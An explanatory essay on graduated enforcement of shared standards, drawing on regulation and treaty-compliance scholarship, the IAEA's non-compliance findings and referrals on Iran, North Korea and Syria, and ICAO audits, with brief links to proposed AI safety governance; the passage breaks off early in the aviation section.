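# Graduated enforcement of shared AI safety standards: findings, referral and public censure

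## What graduated enforcement is and how it is meant to work

Graduated enforcement means responding to broken rules in fixed steps, each more serious than the last. It typically starts with an inspector's question and may end with an official statement naming the offender or referral to a more powerful body. National regulators use it with factories and banks, and can usually impose fines or closures if milder steps fail. International organisations and industry bodies also use it, but often have very few stronger penalties to fall back on.

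A shared standard is a technical or procedural requirement that several states or companies agree to meet. It is hard to enforce when the body that checks compliance cannot fine a member, close its plant or take away its licence. If that body finds a breach, it can ask the member about it, record it, publish it and refer the matter elsewhere. People have argued for decades about whether any of these steps changes the member's conduct. The argument now matters for AI safety too, because AI companies' safety pledges so far lack a full sequence of steps for dealing with a breach.

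### The steps, and who takes them

The ordered steps open to such a body make up its enforcement ladder, and each step is a rung. Ladders differ a good deal in detail, but a generic one looks like this:

| Rung | What happens | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | An inspector or auditor notes something that looks wrong | The inspector |
| Questions | The body asks the party to explain or to supply records | Permanent staff |
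| Finding of non-compliance | The body officially decides that a named party has not met the standard | A board or committee of members, sometimes the head of staff |
| Corrective action plan | The body and the party agree a dated list of repairs | Staff negotiate, a committee approves |
| Public censure | The body publishes a statement, grade or listing that names the party | The board, or a standing rule that makes publication automatic |
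| Referral | The body formally passes the case to another body with wider powers | The board, by vote; the receiving body then makes its own decision |
| Suspension | The party loses votes, services or membership | The full membership, or a large majority of it |

In practice, enforcement systems skip some steps and reorder others. Under nuclear safeguards, for example, referral to the UN Security Council is one of the last steps, while other systems have no outside body to refer cases to and stop at publication.

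The most important transition is from the second step, an observation, to the third, a finding. An observation is one professional's view of what she saw, while a finding is an official act that often needs the agreement of a committee on which the party's allies, customers and rivals all sit, so a case can stall there even when the evidence is complete.

### Penalties the body imposes and costs that come from outside

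A sanction is a penalty that the body imposes, or that others impose on its binding instruction, such as a fine, a ban or a loss of rights. Suspension is the only step on the ladder above that clearly qualifies. A third-party consequence is a disadvantage that outsiders decide for themselves to impose in response to the finding. For example, a bank may drop a client, or a foreign regulator may turn away an airline, without being ordered to.

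Downs (1998) argues in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that much of the disagreement among scholars over whether enforcement matters comes from differences in what they count as enforcement. International lawyers tend to look at the penalties written into an agreement, those in general treaty law, and public condemnation. Political economists also count ad hoc sanctions organised by a few states, the withholding of a loan or technology transfer, and exclusion from an unrelated joint project.

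Much of what is called "enforcement without sanctions" is enforcement by third parties, such as banks. The body can set the size of a fine and lift a suspension once a member has fixed the problem, but it cannot control how third parties respond to a finding. They act only if they trust the finding and have little to lose by acting. They may overreact, keep avoiding a member long after it has fixed the problem, or decide that a very large member is too valuable to shun.

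### Why start gently, and why the gentle steps need something above them

The standard explanation for the shape of enforcement ladders comes from Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), a book about how governments regulate business. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, a later article on the side effects of their approach, calls it arguably the most influential model of regulatory enforcement of recent years. Ayres and Braithwaite depict enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, followed by a warning letter, civil fines, criminal prosecution, temporary closure and, at the tip, permanent loss of the licence to operate. The width of each layer represents its share of enforcement activity, so nearly all enforcement happens at the bottom. The regulator follows tit-for-tat, a strategy from game theory, by cooperating until the firm cheats, then getting tougher,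 then easing off once the firm complies again.

Their case for starting gently is partly about money, since a mining inspectorate that prosecutes first will spend more time in court than in mines. Punishment also encourages firms to look for loopholes, which the state then tries to close with ever more specific rules. The case is also about motives. After years of interviewing executives and following inspectors in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies, Braithwaite concluded that most business people want both to make money and to think of themselves as responsible, and that which motive is stronger varies from day to day. An inspector who treats such a person as a crook weakens their motive to be responsible. Friendly inspectors also learn more. Safety directors would take them aside to point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix.

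Some firms will exploit a regulator that relies on persuasion alone. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls in the Second World War. He estimated that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the remaining 75 percent would probably comply, but only as long as the threat against the evaders was credible. Firms also have a reason to stall when compliance is expensive and enforcement is a negotiation, because each month of talks postpones the expense. The pyramid removes that advantage only if stalling moves the firm up to a more severe level of enforcement.

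A severe penalty does not solve this by itself. A regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air cannot use it for an ordinary breach, and the station knows that. Intermediate steps give the regulator something it could plausibly do next. But Ayres and Braithwaite also insist on keeping the most severe penalty, because they argue that removing it would weaken persuasion at the earliest stage too.

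The evidence supports that last claim less well than its fame suggests. A study of ninety-six Australian agencies found a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them, a pattern the book calls the "benign big gun". The data could not show whether those agencies got better results than the others. Some of the book's own material points the other way. Where nursing home inspectors never prosecuted anybody, for-profit homes still quite often agreed to costly changes, saying that it was the law or that the inspector was right about the residents. British water pollution inspectors, who had only trivial fines available, relied on bluff, presenting the process as certain to end in something unpleasant. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that the bluff would last long against a firm willing to go to court. A later article, *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, rejects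 the big gun as a general theory of social action, citing research by Erica Chenoweth and colleagues in which nonviolent civil resistance succeeded twice as often as armed struggle. Armed struggle is very different from inspection, but the finding does count against the idea that a harsher maximum sanction always helps.

If the theory is right, the milder measures of a body that cannot impose sanctions will persuade only those already willing to comply, unless an outside party can impose sanctions.

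### Do most breaches come from inability or from choice?

Scholars of treaties have had much the same dispute about states rather than firms. One side, which its critics call the managerial school, treats breaches as problems to manage. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that states seldom make a calculated decision to break a treaty. More often the text was unclear, the state lacked the means to do what it had promised, or the change takes years and compliance was judged too early. Their best example is a reporting duty under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals. Four years after the treaty was signed, only about half its members had fully complied with the duty. An expert group set up by the members found that most of the states that had not reported were developing countries that could not collect the figures without technical help.

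On this view, the sensible response is to clarify the rule, send experts and money, and make everyone's performance visible. States rarely use sanctions because they are costly, hard to organise and may not work. A treaty also doesn't need perfect compliance, as long as deviation stays within a range the parties can accept. American drivers, for example, average perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit on interstate highways, and the police tolerate it.

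The evidence Chayes and Chayes give does not fully support the claim about motives. They rely mostly on general familiarity with foreign affairs and on a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who searched two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty interesting cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply. They acknowledge that nobody can measure the overall level of compliance, and that they assume a general tendency to comply because they find the assumption useful.

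Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that high compliance may mean only that the treaties required little. Their argument is mostly about selection: states choose which treaties to sign, and they avoid those they expect to break. A school board member could make a similar mistake when checking whether a 75 percent cut in rehearsals has hurt her local orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, hears few wrong notes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked that orchestras play easier pieces when they are short of rehearsal time.

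Downs and colleagues propose measuring a treaty's difficulty by its "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway. Deeper agreements raise the reward for cheating, so they need the threat of a heavier punishment, one that would harm the cheating state at least as much as it gained from the breach. In a model of two countries that would otherwise charge each other tariffs of 100 percent, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if cheating brings two rounds of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, and past a cut of about 37 percent even permanent retaliation is not enough.

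Downs later examined whether real treaties follow this pattern. Of fifty multilateral environmental agreements that the United States had signed, thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten named a specific sanction, fine or procedure. Depth and strength of enforcement were strongly correlated (0.74), but the measure of depth is crude, as Downs himself says. It attributes to each treaty all the change in behaviour since its signing, including change that would have happened anyway. The correlation also can't show that the enforcement clauses caused the depth. It is equally consistent with governments insisting on such clauses when the stakes are high because they believe in them, whether or not the clauses work.

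He has a better point about the rarity of punishment. A threat that works never has to be carried out, so punishment could be rare even if it were important, and its rarity is not the sign of unimportance that the managerial side takes it to be. He also doubts that inability to comply can be so clearly separated from a choice not to. Negotiators sometimes leave a clause vague on purpose, and a ministry may lack inspectors because nobody in government wanted to pay for any. If the usual response to a breach is a grant, other states may decide that compliance is not urgent.

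The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Chayes and Chayes accept that states water down treaties they doubt they can keep, and see the weak first version as a start that later rounds can build on. Their example of a tolerated violation also supports both views. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed such radars only on the periphery of the country. The United States never seriously considered leaving the treaty. It complained for years and tied the matter to progress on future arms agreements, until Moscow admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. A managerialist can call that patient diplomacy, but the tie to future agreements is what a political economist means by a penalty from outside the treaty.

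If the enforcement school is right, graduated systems that use only mild measures, such as public censure, should work well for undemanding standards and badly for demanding ones. The schools differ on this prediction, but judging which is right would require looking at specific cases.

### Does naming a party change what it does?

Public censure is the strongest measure many bodies have, so it matters whether publicity works. In *Politics by number*, Kelley and Simmons (2015) studied the annual Trafficking in Persons Report, in which the United States government assesses other countries' efforts against human trafficking. They found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them, and that being on its "watch list" was also associated with a higher likelihood of doing so.

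This is evidence that monitoring and grading can get governments to act, even on domestic law. Two things limit how far it applies elsewhere. A new criminal statute is a fairly easy response, and passing one is not the same as reducing trafficking. The publisher is also the United States, which can give or withhold aid, trade and visas. A small secretariat in Geneva that published a watch list would not have that leverage.

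Companies seem to mind bad publicity even when it doesn't cost them money. Braithwaite and Brent Fisse interviewed executives at large corporations that had been through public scandals, and Ayres and Braithwaite report that neither financial damage nor fear of it was widespread. The executives still cared a great deal about their own reputations and their firms'. So censure can hurt directly, before any third party acts, though interviews cannot show how much money a firm would give up to avoid it.

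### The arithmetic of deterrence

A simple inequality puts these pieces together. For a party that can comply and is deciding whether to, breach pays when

**G > p × q × L**

Here G is the gain from the breach, p is the chance of detection, q is the chance that a detected breach reaches the enforcement stage where the party suffers a loss, and L is the size of that loss. The loss may come from a sanction or from third parties.

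Suppose a breach brings a gain of G = 100, the probability of detection is p = 0.6, and the loss is L = 200 if the case reaches the rung that imposes it. If half of all detected breaches reach that rung, q is 0.5 and the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.5 × 200 = 60, so there is still a net gain from breaching. If nine in ten reach it, the expected loss is 108, which is more than the gain. The two are equal when q is about 0.83. If p falls below one half, the expected loss is less than the gain even when every detected breach reaches that rung.

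The television regulator's problem can be shown in the same terms. If it has a penalty of 2,000 but is willing to use it in only 4 percent of detected cases, the expected loss is 48, less than in either example above. Middle rungs can make up the difference. With L = 200 and q = 0.5 again, adding a public censure that follows nine detections in ten and causes the party a loss of 80 raises the expected loss to 0.6 × (0.9 × 80 + 0.5 × 200), or about 103, which is just enough.

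A body without sanctions has little control over L, which depends on outsiders. It has more control over p, through inspections and reporting duties, and over q, through rules that move a case upward unless somebody stops it. Because evidence is often uncertain, raising q also raises the risk of punishing the innocent. Downs notes that a careful system will demand more proof before it penalises anyone. This caution also means that more real breaches stop before the stage that would hurt the party. Delay makes G larger than it looked at the start, since a party whose case takes four years to climb the ladder keeps collecting its gain for those four years.

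The inequality leaves out several things. A party may not know that it is in breach, because the rule is unclear. It may comply without calculating its gains and losses, as most honest taxpayers do, and a threat may then provoke it to resist. Where membership is voluntary, a party may also leave, so suspension can never take away more than membership is worth, and a large L may keep some parties from joining at all.

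The largest omission is incapacity. A state with no trained inspectors and no measuring equipment has not weighed G against L. Doubling L will not provide the equipment, and if the loss takes the form of withdrawn aid or lost trade, it makes the equipment harder to buy. Such a state needs help, but from outside it can look the same as a state that is only pretending to lack capacity, which needs pressure. A corrective action plan is the step best suited to telling them apart. It can supply money and experts and set a date for each repair. If the date passes with the money spent and nothing installed, the plea of incapacity becomes much harder to believe, and the body has a written record to take to the next step.

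## Nuclear safeguards: from inspectors' findings to the UN Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in Vienna in 1957, is the best-known example of a body that cannot punish its members but can refer cases to one that can. People who want a similar body for AI often call it an "IAEA for AI". IAEA inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons do not turn civilian uranium or plutonium into bombs. These states agreed not to build nuclear weapons when they joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Each also signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that lists what the state must declare and what inspectors may see.

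Most of this work is routine. Rafael Grossi, the Agency's Director General, told the Security Council in October 2026 that his inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the year before and had drawn conclusions about 179 states (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026). Only six states have ever received a formal finding of non-compliance.

### The steps in Article XII.C

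The IAEA Statute sets out the enforcement ladder in one paragraph, Article XII.C:

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states.
3. If the Board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it calls on the state to remedy it "forthwith".
4. The Board reports the non-compliance to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.
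5. If the state does not fully correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off assistance and ask for materials and equipment back.

The Board can find a state in breach by a simple majority, and no member has a veto. Setting a budget takes two thirds of the votes. Step 4 moves the case to the Security Council, where any one of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto action.

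The "reasonable time" in the Statute applies only to step 5. Nothing in the paragraph lets the Board delay its report while it waits for the state to improve. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes the process as automatic in theory, because the Statute uses the word "shall" at each stage. In practice, Findlay's *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (2015) found that no case up to then had followed the Statute's path.

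There is no agreed definition of non-compliance. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, reads it as a material breach serious enough to deserve the Security Council's attention, and wants the IAEA and its members to settle on a common understanding. Findlay doubts that a definition would help much, since the difficult cases are the ambiguous ones, and he would rather leave the IAEA's Board of Governors some flexibility. He also approves of the IAEA staff's 2003 decision that they no longer had to use the word "non-compliance" in their reports. The staff now supply the facts, and the governments on the Board are responsible for deciding whether a state has failed to comply.

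### When inspectors cannot tell

Inspectors are more likely to find traces of uranium where there should be none, or to be refused access, than to find a finished bomb. The diplomats who negotiated the standard safeguards agreement around 1970 anticipated this and included a second route to the Security Council, which Carlson explains in detail.

Paragraph 18 of the standard text lets the Board tell a state that an action is "essential and urgent" for verifying that no nuclear material has gone to weapons. Under paragraph 19, if the Agency still cannot verify that all nuclear material has stayed out of weapons, the Board may make the reports that Article XII.C provides for. It must first consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board.

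The Board therefore needs only good grounds for saying that the Agency cannot rule out diversion, not evidence of a weapon. On Carlson's reading, obstructing inspectors is itself a sufficient ground for a finding, so a state can't benefit from the resulting lack of evidence. He does not think ignorance alone is enough, however. To conclude that diversion took place, the Board should have evidence that makes it more likely than not, and the Agency must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation.

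The word "may" in paragraph 19 has caused some argument because it seems to leave reporting to the Board's discretion. Carlson concluded from the negotiating record that the drafters meant it to let the Board report even without proof. He did not think it allowed the Board to make a finding without reporting it.

### The penalties the Agency holds itself

The Agency has a few sanctions of its own. It can cut off assistance, recall equipment, and suspend a member that has "persistently violated" its obligations. Suspension requires a recommendation from the Board and a two-thirds vote in the General Conference, where every member sits.

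These powers date from the 1950s, when governments expected the Agency to supply much of the world's nuclear fuel and equipment. The Statute calls the party in breach the "recipient State". A country that builds its own centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, loses little when the Agency ends a technical aid project. In June 1994 the Board suspended all non-medical assistance to North Korea, and North Korea left the Agency within days.

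Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat, in *IAEA safeguards sanctions*, observe that the formal sanctions behind safeguards are practically limited to those in the Statute. They put more weight on notification. A report to all members and to the General Assembly alerts every government, and each can then decide how to react. Any such reaction would be a third-party consequence that does not depend on the Security Council.

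### The findings so far

Carlson lists six states up to 2022. He dates Iran's first case to 2006, when it was reported to the Security Council, but the Board had made its finding in September 2005. The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| State | Finding | Report to the Security Council | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | July 1991 | At once | The Council had already ordered Iraq to disarm after the Gulf War, and inspectors dismantled its nuclear programme |
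| Romania | June 1992 | For information only | The new government had itself disclosed its predecessor's breach, and the Council took no action |
| North Korea | April 1993 (28–2–4) | At once | A mild Council resolution, a deal in 1994, withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and a nuclear test in 2006 |
| Libya | March 2004 (no vote) | For information only | Libya had already agreed to give up its weapons programme |
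| Iran | September 2005 (22–1–12) | February 2006 (27–3–5) | Council sanctions from December 2006, then the nuclear deal of 2015 |
| Syria | June 2011 (17–6–11) | At once | The Council took no action |
| Iran | June 2025 (19–3–11) | September 2026 (23–3–8) | Russia and China vetoed a resolution on the panel that monitors sanctions |

Only the North Korean, Syrian and Iranian cases give much evidence of how a finding affects a government that wants to resist it. The last column does not isolate the effect of the finding, because Libya and Romania had stopped before the Board acted and Iraq had just lost a war.

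### South Korea, Egypt and the charge of politics

The Board did not find South Korea or Egypt non-compliant, although both had committed serious breaches. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers and, years earlier, had separated a little plutonium, without telling the Agency. Soon afterwards inspectors learned that Egypt had failed to declare nuclear material and experiments. Carlson writes that the Board nevertheless took both cases very seriously.

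Critics of the Agency, including Iran, say the Board treats friends of the United States leniently. Carlson offers a technical explanation. When a state has failed to declare something, he argues, the Agency should presume that the state may be hiding a diversion until it shows otherwise. The relevant factors are the quantity and quality of the material, whether the work fits a plausible route to a bomb, and whether the state cooperates. He attributes the failures in South Korea and Egypt to poor training, weak regulators and misunderstanding, and considers an undeclared enrichment plant much more serious.

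His explanation is reasonable as far as it goes, but Romania's case counts against it. Romania's breach also involved a very small quantity of plutonium, and its government also cooperated fully, yet the Board reported it to the Council. The obvious difference is that by 1992 the regime responsible for Romania's breach had fallen and the new government had no wish to protect the old one's reputation, whereas a finding in 2004 would have embarrassed a sitting government with powerful allies.

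Diplomacy delayed the first finding of non-compliance against Iran. In November 2003 the Director General sent the Board a long account of how Iran had hidden nuclear work for eighteen years. The Board deplored the breaches but did not call them non-compliance, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Tehran and had just persuaded it to suspend enrichment. The Board made the finding nearly two years later, after the diplomacy had failed and Iran had restarted part of the work. The finding cited the same 2003 report, and the facts about those breaches had not changed.

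Voting patterns support the same conclusion. Russia and China abstained on the 2005 finding and voted for the 2006 referral. They voted against every resolution on Iran from June 2025 to September 2026, although by then Iran had far more enriched uranium and inspectors had far less access. In between, their relations with Washington had collapsed, and Israel and the United States had bombed Iran. The bombing is a principled reason to object as well as a political one.

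The charge is partly right, because politics strongly influences whether and when the Board acts on a breach. There is much less evidence that the Board invents breaches. In every case where it made a finding, inspectors had first reported undeclared work or a refusal to cooperate. Findlay says political controversy has surrounded all the cases and calls it inevitable, since governments with different allegiances make the final judgement. In the deterrence inequality given earlier, a party with friendly governments on the Board can expect a lower q, the chance that a detected breach reaches the stage that hurts the violator.

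### North Korea leaves the treaty

A state that objects to the whole procedure can move to leave the treaty, as North Korea did. In 1992 inspectors took samples which suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The Agency asked to see two undeclared sites, but North Korea refused, and on 12 March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT.

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if the state itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The standard safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state belongs to the treaty, so a state that leaves also ends the inspectors' right to look at most of its facilities.

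The Board made its finding on 1 April 1993 and reported it immediately. In May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and China allowed the resolution to pass by abstaining. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. Under a deal signed in October 1994, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal kept the reactor shut for several years, and a managerialist would count it as a success for patient negotiation. The referral contributed mainly by bringing the United States into the talks.

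The deal broke down in late 2002, when Washington accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 announced its withdrawal again, this time for good. The Board referred the case back to the Security Council in February. The Council took no enforcement measures until 2006, the year North Korea tested its first bomb.

Censure, like suspension, has less effect on a state that gains little from membership. By the time North Korea withdrew from the NPT, membership brought it little except inspections. Most other members also get trade in nuclear fuel, technical help and some protection from suspicion, and no other state has withdrawn.

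The Council could discourage states from leaving the treaty by deciding in advance how it will treat any that withdraw after a finding of non-compliance. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* discusses generic resolutions of this kind, which would not affect states in good standing. The advantage is that permanent members would vote before they knew whether the next case involved an ally. But all five would have to agree to give up some of their freedom to protect allies.

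### Iran's first referral

Inspectors began to examine Iran's hidden nuclear work after an opposition group revealed an enrichment site at Natanz in 2002. On 24 September 2005, the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors found that Iran had not complied with its safeguards agreement, but left open when it would report the case to the UN Security Council. It voted to do so on 4 February 2006, a little over four months later.

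Iran responded to the referral by reducing inspectors' access, so a step meant to deter cheating also made it harder to detect. Since late 2003, Iran had voluntarily applied the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives the Agency wider access to sites and information. According to the IAEA (2025), it stopped doing so in February 2006, the month of the referral.

The Council was still fairly united at this point. It first demanded that Iran suspend enrichment and cooperate with inspectors. When Iran refused, the Council adopted resolution 1737 in December 2006 with no votes against. The resolution banned trade in sensitive nuclear goods and set up a committee to supervise the sanctions. Russia and China also voted for the further rounds of sanctions that followed until 2010.

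Iran kept enriching uranium throughout, and went from a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000 by 2013. UN sanctions made parts harder to buy and gave governments a common legal basis for refusing business, but they did not stop the programme. American and European restrictions on Iran's oil and banks, which went well beyond what the Council had ordered, probably did more economic damage.

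The 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, suspended the UN sanctions in return for limits on Iran's programme, including a 3.67 percent cap on enrichment. The United States also made a concession by accepting that Iran would keep enriching uranium. In December 2015, ten years after the finding, the Director General delivered a "final assessment" of the old questions about weapons research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). Sanctions helped produce the deal, but it is hard to say how much, because the US concession accompanied them.

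The negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal designed a mechanism, which diplomats call the snapback, to stop any permanent member of the Security Council from vetoing the return of sanctions. Under resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, a participant could notify the Council of a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. If a permanent member vetoed that vote, the sanctions would still return.

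The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran started to exceed its limits the following year. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback. According to a United Nations transcript, the British delegate said that the process finished on 28 September 2025 and brought six resolutions back into force.

### The second finding and the fifteen-month wait

By then the Board had made a new finding based on different facts. Inspectors had detected man-made uranium particles at places Iran had never declared. In five resolutions between June 2020 and November 2024, the Board asked Iran for an explanation. Iran maintained that it had declared everything it was required to.

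The sixth resolution passed on 12 June 2025 by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against it, according to SpaceWar's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). The text, IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), names three sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The Agency had concluded that they were part of an organised, undeclared programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran had stored leftover material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad until 2018, then moved it to an unknown location.

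The Board used both routes in the rules. It found that Iran's failure to cooperate was non-compliance under Article XII.C, and it found under the clause based on paragraph 19 that the Agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. It then postponed the report the Statute requires, promising to address the report's "timing and content" later.

Iran immediately announced a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at its underground Fordow plant, according to DW. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. By the end of June the Agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, and Iran had suspended cooperation.

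The order of these events matters for judging Iran's defence. In its 2025 resolution, the Board "finds" non-compliance. In its resolution of 10 June 2026, IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), it only "recalls" that finding and regrets that Iran has failed to remedy it. Some accounts confuse this order. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), for example, is wrong to date the finding to June 2026 and to attribute it to Iran's refusal to admit inspectors to the bombed sites.

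The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, lists three chances to report that the Board passed up between those two resolutions, in September 2025, November 2025 and March 2026. The November meeting did adopt a resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium stockpile, and Iran responded by cancelling an arrangement for the return of inspectors, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026. The June 2026 resolution passed by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, and again the Board said only that it stood ready to report.

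The IAEA board finally referred Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The board's 35th member could not vote because it had fallen behind on its dues, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*.

Almost fifteen months had passed since the finding. The delay left room for talks, and the sponsors present it as patience, but Iran gave inspectors less access at the end than at the beginning. The Agency estimates that before the 2025 strikes Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, and it has not been able to verify what happened to that uranium. The bombing is part of the reason, so it would be unfair to blame the delay alone. Still, the Board had made reporting to the Security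 Council look optional, and Iran had little reason to expect the next meeting to be different.

### Iran's objections and the sponsors' reply

Iran says it was never in non-compliance. bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) reported that foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei blamed the supposed violations on the American and Israeli attacks. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador in Vienna, said the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". Deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi accused the attackers of disrupting inspections and then using the disruption as a pretext.

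This does not answer the original finding, which predates the bombing and concerns material that went missing years earlier, but it is a better answer to the later complaint about access. Carlson points to a safeguards clause that covers sites too dangerous to enter, but it requires the state and the Agency to promptly arrange another way for inspectors to do their job. He would call it a refusal to cooperate if the state made no good-faith effort to find one. Iran has also not supplied the updated account of its material that the Board requested. Writing one would not require inspectors to enter a ruined tunnel, though Iran may not know exactly what survived.

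Another objection is about fairness. The June 2026 resolution does not mention the attacks on facilities that were under Agency safeguards, and Baghaei complained of the same omission in the September text. He also noted that about a third of the Board had opposed the September resolution or withheld support. Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis" and politicises a technical matter.

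The sponsors mostly replied by citing the text of the Statute. They argued that the Board had to report the non-compliance it had found, and that the resolution served the "one narrow purpose" of meeting that duty. The EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, also called the referral a procedural step that the Statute required. They are right about the wording, but their position is less convincing because the same governments had for over a year treated the duty as something they could postpone, and saw a need for urgency only when diplomacy stalled.

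Few people expected the threat of Council action to change Iran's mind, which is what supporters of a referral usually hope for. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation that works on preventing wars, told AFP the move was "an exercise in futility" (Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026). Iran said afterwards that it was willing to accept inspections, but only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

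### A united Council and a divided one

After the referral, the Council's first dispute was over the bodies that oversee its sanctions on Iran. On 10 September, Western members pressed to revive the committee that supervises the sanctions, and Russia and China resisted (Massoud, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). A week later, the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported that the two had vetoed an American draft to extend the mandate of the panel of experts that tracks violations (*Russia, China veto US backed anti-Iran resolution at UN Security Council*, 2026). The General Assembly cannot overturn a veto, but it examined this one on 1 October (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026).

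On 27 October the Council met to hear Grossi. Russia and China tried to block the meeting, but the veto does not apply to the agenda, and they lost the vote 11 to 2, with 2 abstentions. Grossi asked Iran for access without further delay. Iran's representative accused the Council of a double standard because it had said nothing about the strikes. By then, inspectors were working only at the Bushehr power station.

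Russia argued that the discussion should be blocked because the Council's business with Iran had ended in October 2025, when resolution 2231 was due to expire. China and Iran also hold that the whole file closed then, while Britain, France, Germany and others hold that the snapback came first and was valid, so the old sanctions, the committee and the panel all came back (Security Council Report, 2025). A veto could not stop the snapback from restoring sanctions, but a permanent member can still obstruct their enforcement.

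Much the same happened with North Korea. After its first nuclear test, the Council passed repeated rounds of sanctions until 2017, all with Russian and Chinese support. The sanctions made the programme slower and more expensive but did not stop it. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that had been documenting violations, though the sanctions remained in force.

Council unity therefore seems necessary for a referral to add much, but it is not sufficient. In Iraq the Council was united, its inspectors had sweeping powers, and the defeated government could not keep them out. In Iran before 2015, unity produced a legal ban, shared sanctions and eventually a negotiated deal. It achieved least with North Korea, which already had the plutonium for a bomb and was willing to accept isolation. These are very few cases, and each involved many other factors.

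When the Council is divided, referral has so far achieved almost nothing beyond what the Agency could have achieved by publishing its report. Syria is the clearest example. In 2007 Israel bombed a building there that the Agency later judged was very likely an undeclared reactor. The Board referred the case to the Council in 2011 over Russian and Chinese opposition, and the Council discussed it but took no action. The Assad government kept refusing to let inspectors return to the site, and its successor agreed to open it in 2025.

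Iran's position is different because Western governments hold that six older resolutions bind every UN member, while Russia holds that they have lapsed. A government that accepts the Western reading has to block the trade the resolutions prohibit, while one that accepts the Russian reading can continue trading as before. Banks, shipping companies and customs offices have to follow their own government's reading.

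## Aviation safety: from audit findings to a public warning

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency in Montreal with 193 member states, sets safety standards for international flights. It cannot ground an airline, and it has no equivalent of the Security Council to refer cases to. Its strongest regular measure is a public warning that a government is not properly supervising its airlines, airports, aircraft or air traffic control. ICAO's officials issue these warnings by following a timetable that the member states approved in advance, whereas the governments on the IAEA's Board vote on each case.

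ICAO audits the national authorities that license pilots and certify airlines, and leaves the inspection of airlines to them. Some proposals for an international AI body would copy this approach by certifying jurisdictions. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, a member state must accept another's certificates for aircraft and crew as long as the issuing state's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. Japan's regulator, for example, therefore has to rely on Thailand's, and an ICAO audit gives it some evidence about whether that reliance is justified.

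### Standards and the right to differ

ICAO's Council of 36 elected member states adopts a new standard by a two-thirds vote. All ICAO members then have three months to object, and the standard takes effect unless a majority do, according to David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz's ICAO chapter in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024).

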